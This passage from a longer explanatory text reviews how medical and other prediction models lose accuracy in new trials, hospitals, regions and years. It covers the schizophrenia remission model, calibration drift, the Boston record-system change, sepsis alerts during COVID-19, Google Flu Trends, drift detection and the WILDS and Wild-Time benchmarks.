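Antipsychotic drugs help some people with schizophrenia much more than others, and doctors mostly find the right one by trial and error. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could predict who would improve. The model was a research exercise that no clinic ever used.

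The data came from five international trials that ran between 2004 and 2009. Each trial randomly assigned patients to an antipsychotic or a placebo and rated their symptoms on the same scale. The 1,513 patients with results after four weeks were 321 adults in their first episode of schizophrenia, 911 adults with chronic schizophrenia from two trials, 99 older adults and 182 teenagers.

The model predicted which patients would be in remission, with core symptoms no worse than mild, after four weeks. It used 217 predictors, including age, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, blood tests and the assigned treatment. The researchers used an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of less useful predictors, often to zero. They tested it in four ways and scored it by balanced accuracy, on which guessing would score 0.50.

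| Patients in the test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Tests above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Two thirds of the drop in accuracy, from 0.72 to 0.60, happened within the trial, although the study is known for the contrast between high accuracy within a trial and near-chance accuracy outside it. This part is overfitting, which means that the model learned accidental patterns in its training patients that do not hold for other patients. Only the drop from 0.60 to 0.54 could come from differences between trials. That drop is small in absolute terms, but it is 60% of the model's already thin margin over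 chance.

Even the 0.60 was probably a little too high, because the researchers tried 400 settings of the model and reported the best one's score on the same held-out patients they had used to choose it.

Chekroud and colleagues suggest three reasons the model failed in new trials. The patients may have differed too much, the trials may not have recorded the most important information, or recovery may depend on how each trial recruited and treated people. However, the trials were fairly similar, and drug-company trials are usually more tightly controlled than ordinary care. A model that cannot transfer between such trials seems unlikely to transfer between clinics.

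Some individual results are also unstable. When *Stabilizing Machine Learning for Reproducible and Explainable Results* (2024) reran the published code with different random seeds (the starting numbers for its random choices), the training-data scores changed substantially for the older adults and for one of the chronic trials. Scores from training on four trials and testing on the fifth changed less.

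### Too many predictors, or trials too different

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* that the model failed mainly because it had too many predictors for the number of patients. Each useless predictor increases the risk that a model will fit a chance pattern.

To test this, they obtained 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same data archive, including the original five. They pooled the patients and split them at random, so that differences between trials could not explain a poor result. They trained elastic nets on 33 predictors: 30 symptom ratings, age, sex and treatment. Balanced accuracy was 0.58. It fell to 0.54, the same as Chekroud and colleagues' score in new trials, when they added 184 columns of random numbers to match the original total of 217 predictors. For random forests, which combine many decision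 trees, balanced accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.53 with 104 random columns added.

More training data helped when there were few predictors. A combination of five types of model scored 0.60 after training on 384 patients and 0.63 after training on 4,384. It scored 0.68 on three trials that it had not trained on, although those trials had no placebo group and fewer dropouts. When the researchers held out each of the 18 trials in turn, 16 of the results were within the range expected if the trials were interchangeable.

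This shows that excess predictors are enough to produce the original result, but Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledge that differences between trials may also have contributed. The original model scored 0.60 within single trials, with the same 217 predictors but far fewer patients than when it trained on four trials together. If excess predictors were the only problem, the larger training sets should have helped. Either the trials differed in ways that affected the predictions, or the choice of settings inflated the 0.60. Hieronymus and colleagues say that their own scores are far from clinically useful.

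### Models that transferred between two schizophrenia trials

Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025) had more success with two quite different groups in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*. One came from an American trial of 594 people with established schizophrenia, and the other from a European trial of 323 people in their first episode. After three months, 31% of the first group and 68% of the second were in remission.

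The American model's balanced accuracy for remission was 69.0% on American patients and 63.5% on European patients, so it lost 29% of its margin over chance (50%). The European model scored 62.4% on European patients and slightly higher, 65.7%, on American patients. Coutts and colleagues chose their settings using different patients from those they used for scoring, so each model's score on its own population is more trustworthy than the 0.60 in the earlier study.

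The result depended on the definition of recovery. Models that predicted whether symptoms would fall by at least 25% were weak in their own trial and failed in the other. Remission is easier to predict because it depends on final severity, and people who start with milder symptoms need less improvement to reach it. When the researchers divided patients into quarters by initial severity, the American model's balanced accuracy was between 50% and 62% within each quarter, below its overall 69%. Initial severity therefore seems to explain much of the model's success, though probably not all of it.

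The models also predicted remission more accurately for men than for women. In the American trial, where 71% of the patients were men, balanced accuracy was 71.0% for men and 63.3% for women. In the European trial, it was 66.1% for men and 61.8% for women. The American model's balanced accuracy was 69.5% for White patients and 66.7% for all others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The European trial, where 96% of the patients were White, had too few other patients for the same comparison.

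Few psychiatric models have been tested even this much. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* cites two earlier reviews in which only 20% and 30% of studies included a test on outside data. Coutts and colleagues write that no model for predicting treatment response in psychiatry has yet reached clinical use.

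## Risk models and flu forecasts as the years pass

Even within one hospital, the data a model receives change over the years. Patients get older, treatments improve and hospitals change how they keep records. These slow changes often leave a model's ranking of patients intact but make its predicted risks wrong. A sudden change, such as new record-keeping software, can also ruin the ranking.

### Steady rankings and drifting risks

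Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, and many patients develop it while in hospital for something else. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues used records of admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 to build seven models that predict it. They then tested each model on records from the next nine years.

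All seven models kept their ability to rank patients, with AUCs of roughly 0.75, but they overestimated the risk of kidney injury. The share of patients who developed it fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*). A model that kept predicting the old average would overstate the risk by about a quarter. Researchers use the term "calibration drift" for this growing gap between predicted and actual risk.

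The AUC can fail to reveal that a model has lost calibration. In a hypothetical example, a model divides 1,000 patients into two equal groups and is perfectly calibrated in its first year. Ten years later, better care has halved everyone's risk, but the model's predictions haven't changed, so they are now twice the actual risk.

| | Predicted risk, both years | Cases in year 1 | Cases in year 10 |
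|---|---|---|---|
| 500 lower-risk patients | 4% | 20 | 10 |
| 500 higher-risk patients | 12% | 60 | 30 |
| AUC | | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The AUC barely changes because three quarters of the cases come from the higher-risk group in both years. But if the hospital gives a preventive drug to everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it now treats 500 people whose real risk is 6%. The hospital could fix this by halving every prediction, and it would need only a recent count of cases to work that out.

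Van Calster and Steyerberg's paper also describes a much larger drift in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. The data covered 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011.

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Actual death rate | 4.1% | 2.8% |

The predicted death rate went from 1.4 times the actual rate to 2.7 times. Patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, so the predicted risk rose. Meanwhile anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, which may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on risky patients. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

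In the kidney study, the overestimate grew over time for the regression models but stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues linked the overestimates mainly to the falling rate of kidney injury, and the differences between models to changes in how strongly each predictor was related to the outcome. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), reports the same pattern for deaths within 30 days of admission, except that a regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest. The greater drift may therefore not be a problem with regression in general.

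Slow change can also make a model worse at ranking patients by risk. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained a sepsis model on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested it on patients from 2017–2019. They illustrated the result with 100 new patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, and an alert at a predicted risk of 10%. The model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it did in its original period. If every score had moved in the same direction, one kind of error would have risen and the other fallen. Both rose, so the model had become worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

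### A new record system in Boston

MIMIC-III is a public collection of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 2001 to 2012. To protect patients' privacy, the public version hides the year of treatment, so most researchers mix all the years together. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained permission to see the real years and tested models in chronological order, as a hospital would have used them.

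Researchers predicted whether a patient would die in intensive care, using 181 laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours of 21,877 stays. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, CareVue, with MetaVision. The code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045, and the other measurements got new codes too. The columns used by a model trained on the old codes were therefore empty in the new records.

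The researchers then had experts group the codes by meaning, so that both heart-rate codes fed a single "heart rate" input, which reduced the number of inputs from 181 to 68. The table shows the largest fall in AUC from 2003, the first test year, to any later year.

| Model | Largest fall, original codes | Largest fall, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
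| LSTM (recurrent neural network) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (recurrent network built for missing data) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

When Nestor and colleagues mixed the years at random, the random forest had an AUC of 0.82 with the original codes. A fall of 0.29 would leave it at 0.53, erasing about nine tenths of its margin over chance. Logistic regression's AUC fell less, partly because it had less room to fall, averaging only 0.64 with the original codes.

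Yearly retraining did not prevent these losses. The researchers retrained every model each year on all earlier records, but in 2008 those records contained almost nothing in the new codes. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. Automatic methods of grouping the codes helped some models but not the random forest or the LSTM.

This was a retrospective test. A hospital with a live model would probably have linked the old codes to the new ones when it changed systems, and the grouping experiment shows how much that helps. Smaller changes are easier to miss. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) warn that even routine updates can change how a record system defines a variable, much as the software update in Aberdeen altered mammograms. They recommend that hospitals check how each model's inputs map onto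 a new system before switching, and watch the inputs and outputs closely afterwards.

### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from Epic's sepsis model after nurses reported too many of them. The hospital's first COVID-19 patient had arrived three to four weeks earlier. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible for the decision, describe the alerts as spurious. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, because many feverish patients now had a virus instead.

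Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, with at most one alert per patient per day. They compared the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
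| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share of patients with alerts rose partly because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and people awaiting routine surgery seldom trigger sepsis alerts. If only patients without alerts had left, the same 953 daily alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the increase, to 21%, reflects 410 more alerts a day, a 43% rise, although the hospitals had a third fewer patients. Two weeks later the daily total had passed 1,500.

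The researchers did not check which alerts were right, so these figures do not show that the model had become less accurate. COVID-19 patients were often very ill, and an alert about one of them might have been justified even if the cause was not bacterial. But hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, and staff could respond to only a limited number. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at large hospitals and varied more at small ones.

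### How often an old model does clearly worse

Cases like these attract attention because something went wrong, so they give little idea of how common harmful drift is. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) looked for it systematically. The study used claims from over 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to predict 242 outcomes, such as a new diagnosis, an abnormal laboratory result or a procedure in the next three months. It tested these outcomes in different years from 2015 to 2020, for a total of 1,010 tasks.

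For each task they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on the current year. Koh and colleagues used the same kind of comparison for the wheat photographs. Testing both models on the same year keeps a harder year from being mistaken for a decline in the old model. A task counted as affected if the old model's AUC was significantly lower than the new model's, by more than 0.01.

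The old model did clearly worse in 98 tasks (9.7%). Of these, 62 were in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted ordinary care. Laboratory results accounted for 32 of the other 36, and some of those involved a change in record-keeping. For example, between 2017 and 2018 laboratories switched to a new formula for kidney function and recorded the results under a different name. When the researchers combined the old and new names into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUC of about 0.91 on the 2018 data.

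Policy changes caused other shifts. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, stopped paying for inpatient consultations in 2019. The share of patients with congestive heart failure who had a consultation fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, so the diagnosis became a much less useful predictor. Relabelling the data cannot correct for this kind of change.

In 93.0% of the tasks, Ji and colleagues also found at least one group of patients for whom the old model did worse. An algorithm searched for the groups with larger errors and could define them partly by the outcome, for instance as people of a certain age who later turned out to have cancer. A hospital could not identify groups defined this way in advance. The result is still a good reason to check accuracy within groups of patients, since an average can hide a loss.

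The old models behind the 9.7% figure were only one year out of date, so the study does not show how losses build up over five or ten years. Some of the 98 losses may also have been small, because the threshold was 0.01.

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reported a much higher figure, with 91% of models getting worse with age. The researchers trained four kinds of model on 32 datasets from health care, transport, finance and weather, and tracked how much each model's error grew from when it was new. The 91% doesn't measure how much worse the models got, and it covers fields such as finance, where conditions change faster than in most hospital wards.

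The choice of baseline also affects which models appear to have deteriorated. Ji and colleagues repeated their analysis by comparing each old model's score with its score the year before, as Vela and colleagues and the Wild-Time benchmark do. This method flagged 72 tasks, but in 35 of them a newly trained model did no better, so the old model's age had not caused the drop. It also missed 61 of the 98 tasks in which retraining would have helped. In one of these, a 2019 model that predicted colonoscopies scored higher in 2020 than in 2019, but a 2020 model scored higher still. Vela and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that errors commonly grow with time, but weak evidence that most old models need replacing.

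Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, covered longer periods with a method called EMDOT. It trains a model on the data available up to a given date and tests it on every later period. They applied it to eight datasets from six sources:

- AUCs were relatively stable for deaths in intensive care (2009–2020), deaths among people waiting for a liver transplant (2005–2017) and findings on chest X-rays (2010–2018).
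- AUCs went up and down in two collections of COVID-19 patients, one of them national and the other from Pennsylvania.
- In three sets of US cancer records that reached back to 1975, several models trained after 1988 dropped sharply around 2003.

The 2003 drop in the lung-cancer data probably occurred because cancer registries withdrew a detailed set of codes for the extent of a tumour, and the models lost that information. Models that used the codes had improved abruptly when the registries introduced them in 1988. The intensive-care records came from the same Boston hospital as Nestor and colleagues' data, but date from after it changed record systems. With one system throughout, the AUC for predicting deaths remained stable for a decade. However, the collection gives only a three-year range for each patient's treatment, which may have hidden brief drops.

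### Models that change the outcomes they predict

A hospital uses a risk score to change what happens to the patient, and if the hospital succeeds, the prediction stops coming true. Weather forecasts don't have this problem because they don't affect the weather.

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 30% risk of dying. Doctors treat everyone whose risk is above 20%, and the treatment halves that risk, so 15 of the patients die instead of 30. An auditor who looks only at the records would conclude that the model overestimates risk by a factor of two. If the hospital then retrains the model on those records, the new version will estimate similar patients' risk at 15%. Doctors will stop treating them because 15% is below the threshold, and deaths will return to 30 in every 100.

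Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the better a model and its treatment work, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate, and that refitting it may be the wrong response. They suggest recording the treatments and including them in the model, so that it can estimate what happens to a patient with and without treatment. This is difficult if doctors treat nearly all high-risk patients because, as Van Calster and Steyerberg point out, nobody then observes what would have happened without treatment.

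In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) used records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions to simulate the use of models that predict death and kidney injury. They varied how well the treatments worked and how often doctors followed the predictions. After a single retraining on outcomes altered by the simulated treatments, the models' specificity fell by between 9% and 39%. Using one model also distorted the data for another, because a treatment that prevents kidney injury may also prevent death.

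The size of those losses depends on the simulation's assumptions, and nobody has measured the effect as carefully in a working hospital. The retrospective studies of kidney injury, Boston intensive care and insurance claims could not have detected it, because no clinician acted on their models. A live model may therefore seem to lose accuracy faster than those studies suggest, even when it is working as intended.

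### Google Flu Trends

The best-known case of drift outside hospitals is Google Flu Trends, a website Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu levels from people's searches. Its estimates were about a day old, while the CDC's figures for the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness arrived one to two weeks late.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) explained the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They took 50 million common search terms and tested each one separately to see how closely its weekly popularity followed the CDC's figures in nine regions of the United States. They ranked the terms by this fit and added up the searches for the best ones, stopping at 45 because further terms made the estimates worse. The final model had a single input, the combined share of searches for those terms:

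logit(share of visits for flu-like illness) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(share of searches)

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), a transformation that keeps the estimated share between 0 and 1. On held-out weeks from 2007 and 2008, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

The weakness came from choosing among 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points to check them against. Flu peaks in winter, and so does interest in many things unrelated to illness. The developers had to remove terms about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. Less obvious winter terms could easily have remained, and these would be shortcuts, like the metal tokens on chest X-rays.

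The 2009 swine flu pandemic departed from the usual seasonal pattern by starting in spring, and Google Flu Trends failed to capture it, as Finlayson and colleagues note. Its estimates for the first wave were far too low. Google revised the model that autumn with a new set of search terms, but from August 2011 the estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks. During the 2012–13 season, they reached more than double the CDC's figure.

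Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) gave two main explanations for Google Flu Trends' errors in *The Parable of Google Flu*. One was overfitting, which the small number of data points made likely, and the other was Google's repeated changes to its search engine. For example, Google began suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who entered symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. News coverage may also have prompted healthy people to search. Google did not publish the full list of search terms, so outsiders could not establish how much each cause contributed.

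The errors were also easy to correct. An estimate that was too high one week was usually too high the next, and the CDC's delayed figures would have revealed this. Lazer and colleagues compared three methods on later data:

| Method | Average error, percentage points of doctor visits |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.49 |
| Projection from the CDC's own delayed figures | 0.31 |
| Both combined | 0.23 |

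A flu forecast should be compared with the CDC's latest number rather than with guessing, because anyone could look that number up. Google Flu Trends was no more accurate than using that number as the forecast. Adding the search data to the CDC data still reduced the error by about a quarter, so the searches did contain useful information.

Later re-analyses support both conclusions. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) combined search data with recent CDC figures and refitted its model every week on the previous two years of data. The model was much more accurate than Google Flu Trends. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) used no search data. Its forecast was the most recent CDC figure, and this also had smaller errors than Google Flu Trends. Google stopped publishing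 its estimates in 2015.

### When to retrain, and how to tell without outcomes

Refitting on recent data worked well for flu forecasts, but it is not always best. Zhou and colleagues compared models trained on only the last four periods with models trained on all past data. Using only recent data worked better for the national COVID-19 records, which were plentiful, had few inputs and changed quickly. In most of the other datasets, the full history was as good or better once a model had been in use for some time, often just because it contained more patients. For lung cancer, models trained on the full history also avoided the drop in 2003, because they had learned to predict without the codes that the registries withdrew.

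Neural networks had the highest AUCs for all three cancers on randomly mixed years, but logistic regression, a simpler model, overtook them after about 30 years for breast cancer, five for colon cancer and four for lung cancer. In their review of ways to detect and correct drift, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) warn that updating a model on new patients may make it lose what it had learned about rare diseases. Davis and colleagues recommend updating when performance changes rapidly, not only at fixed yearly or half-yearly intervals.

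That requires a hospital to notice the change. If outcomes arrive quickly, staff can compare predictions with results, but for a model of five-year cancer survival they would have to wait five years. Guan and colleagues describe a common substitute, which is to raise an alarm when the inputs or predictions no longer look like those from an earlier period. This can cause false alarms, since many shifts do no harm.

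Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tried to detect only the harmful shifts. Their method, D3M, trains a network whose last layer holds a range of plausible decision rules instead of a single one. On familiar patients these rules mostly agree, because the training data leave little room for doubt. On unfamiliar patients they are free to differ. The method works in three steps:

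1. It draws many rules from the range and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the model's main prediction on a batch of held-out cases.
2. It repeats this on many batches to find out how much disagreement is normal.
3. In use, it does the same for each new batch of unlabelled cases and raises an alarm if the disagreement is above, say, 90% of the normal values.

The researchers tested D3M on three datasets with a known loss of accuracy and compared it with several other methods, including Detectron, an earlier one based on disagreement. The table gives the share of tests in which each method raised the alarm.

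| New data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
| A new set of everyday photographs | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Lymph-node slides from another hospital | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

D3M was no better than Detectron overall, and its results on the heart-disease records varied widely from run to run. Its practical advantage is that, unlike Detectron, it doesn't need the original training data or further training at the hospital. Privacy rules or limited computing power may rule these out.

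Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model to predict death within 14 days, using hospital records from before 2018. Over the following half-years it lost little or no accuracy, and D3M rarely raised a false alarm. When they instead trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with a growing share of patients from other age groups, its accuracy clearly fell and D3M detected the drop.

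No method of this kind can detect every failure. If the patients look the same but the correct answer for them has changed, as when Medicare stopped paying for consultations, the inputs and the disagreement between rules stay the same. Only outcomes, or someone who knows about the new policy, can reveal the problem. Simple counts can still catch many problems. In the London breast-screening test, recall rates revealed one within about two weeks. The surge in sepsis alerts in 2020 was visible just as quickly, but the counts alone could not show whether the model was wrong or the patients were sicker.

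## Benchmarks of change across hospitals, regions and years

Each case so far concerns one kind of prediction, and many became well known because something went wrong. Benchmarks cover more kinds of prediction. They are public collections of datasets with fixed rules for training and testing, so researchers can compare methods on equal terms. WILDS, Wild-Time and TableShift together measure the effect of natural shifts on 31 tasks, from finding tumours to predicting loan repayments. Their builders deliberately chose tasks on which models got clearly worse, so the average drop probably overstates what a typical model loses.

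### How WILDS was built

Koh and colleagues adapted ten existing datasets for WILDS with help from specialists in each field. They accepted a dataset only if its shift resembled one from real use and substantially lowered a standard model's score. The training data also had to come from several sources, such as different hospitals, so that a model had some chance of learning what stays the same across them.

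Some tasks test a model on new sources. Others test it on familiar groups and report the score for the group on which it does worst. The results also use different baselines, which the last column of the table gives:

- "Old sources" is the same model's score on held-back data from its training sources.
- "Mixed training" is the comparison already described for the wheat photographs, with a second model trained partly on data from the new setting.
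- "Average" is the same model's score across all groups.
- "Random split" is the score when researchers divide all the data at random.

| Task | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new wildlife cameras | F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | Old sources |
| Tumour tissue, new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | Old sources |
| Genetic treatment of cells, new laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | Mixed training |
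| Biological activity of molecules, new structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | Random split |
| Wheat heads, new countries | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 | Mixed training |
| Toxic online comments, worst demographic group | Accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | Average |
| Land use, later years and worst region | Accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | Mixed training |
| Village wealth, new countries, worse of urban and rural | Correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 | Mixed training |
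| Star ratings, reviewer at the 10th percentile | Accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 | Average |
| Code completion, new projects | Accuracy | 75.4 | 67.9 | Old sources |

F1 combines the share of a species' animals that the model finds with the share of its identifications of that species that are right. Average precision summarises the share of a model's positive predictions that are right across different thresholds.

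The largest gap, 36 points for toxic comments, is the difference between the model's average accuracy and its accuracy on the hardest group of comments, with groups defined by whether the comments are toxic and which demographic identity they mention. It does not measure a loss from moving the model to a new setting.

The gap for star ratings is similar. Among reviewers the model had never seen, average accuracy was 71.9%, 18 points higher than accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Chance explains part of this gap. Each reviewer supplied only 75 reviews, so the 10th percentile would be about 65% even if the model were equally accurate for every reviewer. Moving to new reviewers had a much smaller effect, lowering average accuracy from the 74.7% measured for reviewers in the training data.

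### Tumour slides from a fifth hospital

The tumour task uses 50 lymph node slides from patients with breast cancer, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into about 450,000 small patches, half with tumour tissue at the centre and half without, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on patches from three hospitals, used patches from the fourth to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and ran the final test on patches from the fifth.

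| Source of the patches | Mean accuracy, ten training runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Three training hospitals | 93.2% | 5.2 |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9% | 3.1 |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3% | 6.4 |

The model lost 53% of its margin over chance at the fifth hospital but only 19% at the fourth. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the final test because its slides looked the most different, so the 53% loss is closer to a bad case than a typical one. The 19% loss is probably a little too low, because the researchers stopped training when accuracy at the fourth hospital was highest.

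The starting score is also inflated, because the held-back patches came from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches overlapped. A hospital would never need a model to label part of a slide when experts had already labelled the rest.

To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were harder, the researchers moved one of its ten slides into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which is strong evidence that much of the drop occurred because the model hadn't been trained on slides from that hospital.

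The ten training runs differed only in their random starting numbers, yet their accuracy at the fifth hospital varied widely. Results from the other four hospitals did not reliably predict which runs would do well there. A developer who trained one model and tested it at one new hospital could therefore get a reassuring or an alarming result partly by luck.

The hospitals differed mainly in the colour of the stain that laboratories use to make tissue visible. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work by Tellez and colleagues that closed the accuracy gap on a version of this dataset by varying the colours of the training images. This worked because the researchers knew that stain colour was what had changed.

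### Land use in Africa after 2016

In the land-use task, a model sorts satellite images into 62 categories, such as shopping malls and schools. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. Average accuracy fell from 59.7% on images from the earlier years to 53.0% on the later ones, but results differed greatly between regions.

| Region | Accuracy, earlier years | Accuracy, later years |
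|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

The model's accuracy on images from Africa was among the highest in the earlier years and by far the lowest in the later ones. Testing on the earlier images alone would not have shown that the model would fail there.

A shortage of training images does not by itself explain the model's lower accuracy in Africa, because Oceania supplied even fewer and the model did better there than anywhere else in the later years. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings in Oceania look more like those in regions with plenty of data. They also found that Africa had an unusual mix of categories, with many more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. Accuracy declined gradually over time, with no sudden drop when a new satellite sensor came into use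 in 2014.

The official gap of 16.3 points is smaller than Africa's fall of almost 37 because it compares the old model with a mixed-training baseline, a model trained on the same number of images, half of them from 2013 or later. The baseline reached 48.6% accuracy in its worst region. Training on newer images therefore recovered much of the lost accuracy, but some of the later African images may also have been harder to classify. Compared with the baseline, the old model lost about a third of its margin over chance.

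### Village wealth in new countries

Household surveys are expensive, and most African countries go at least four years between national surveys of wealth or consumption, so researchers have tried to estimate wealth from satellite images. The WILDS task covers 19,669 villages in 23 African countries and includes a measure of each place's brightness at night. The model learns from 13 or 14 countries and predicts an index of household assets in four or five others. Koh and colleagues repeated this with five different groups of test countries.

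Across all villages, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.78 in new countries, compared with 0.83 for a model trained on villages from every country. This loss is small, but much of the correlation comes from distinguishing towns from countryside, and towns are richer almost everywhere. The benchmark therefore scores urban and rural places separately and reports the lower correlation. On that measure, the correlation was 0.45 in new countries, compared with 0.60 for the model trained on every country.

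A correlation of 0.60 means that the predictions account for 36% of the variation in wealth, and one of 0.45 means about 20%. An aid agency trying to find the poorest villages within a rural district would notice this loss far more than the small change in the overall figure.

Some visual signs of wealth may also differ between countries. In Kenya and Uganda, households with metal roofs tend to be richer than those with thatched roofs. A model that had learned this rule would overestimate the wealth of poor households in a country where they also have metal roofs. This would be concept shift, but the experiment did not measure how much of the loss it caused.

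### Wild-Time and models that meet the future

WILDS mostly covers new places and people. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) collected five datasets with six tasks in which the data change gradually over time. For each task, they trained a model on earlier years and tested it on later ones. To check whether the later years were simply harder, they also trained a second model on all years and tested it on the later ones.

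| Task | Training years | Test years | Score, training years | Score, test years | Score, test years, after training on all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook photographs | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% | 94.6% |
| Land use from satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.2% |
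| Death in hospital (AUC) | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Topic of a news headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Subject of a research paper from its title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% |

The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the average fall in the results above is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. The average also combines very different time intervals. Few people would use a model trained on portraits from before 1971 to classify portraits from 2013, but a newsroom might well use a three-year-old headline classifier.

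Accuracy did not always decline steadily over time. On the yearbook photographs, models did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s, presumably because fashions had become more like those in the training data. The research papers include a clearer case of concept shift. Papers with titles about attacks on neural networks were once usually classified under computer security, but increasingly appeared under machine learning.

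Both hospital tasks use records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with codes for each patient's diagnoses and treatments as inputs. The AUC for predicting death fell by 0.18, or 44% of its margin over chance. Training on all years restored the AUC completely, so the later patients were not intrinsically harder to rank.

This result is surprising because Zhou and colleagues found that AUCs for predicting death stayed fairly stable in intensive-care records from the same hospital and roughly the same years. The inputs may explain the difference. Yao and colleagues used codes from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, and American hospitals moved to the tenth revision in October 2015, during the test period. If the later records contained few of the old codes, the model would have had little information, much as happened when the hospital replaced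 its record system in 2008.

For readmission, adding later years to the training data lowered accuracy on those years from 61.3% to 57.2%, which suggests that the later patients were harder to predict or that the training was unstable. Yao and colleagues write that the comparison rules out harder test years for every task, but the readmission result doesn't support that. They also don't make clear whether some test cases were in the all-years training data, which would make the scores in the last column too high.

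### The shifts that did little harm

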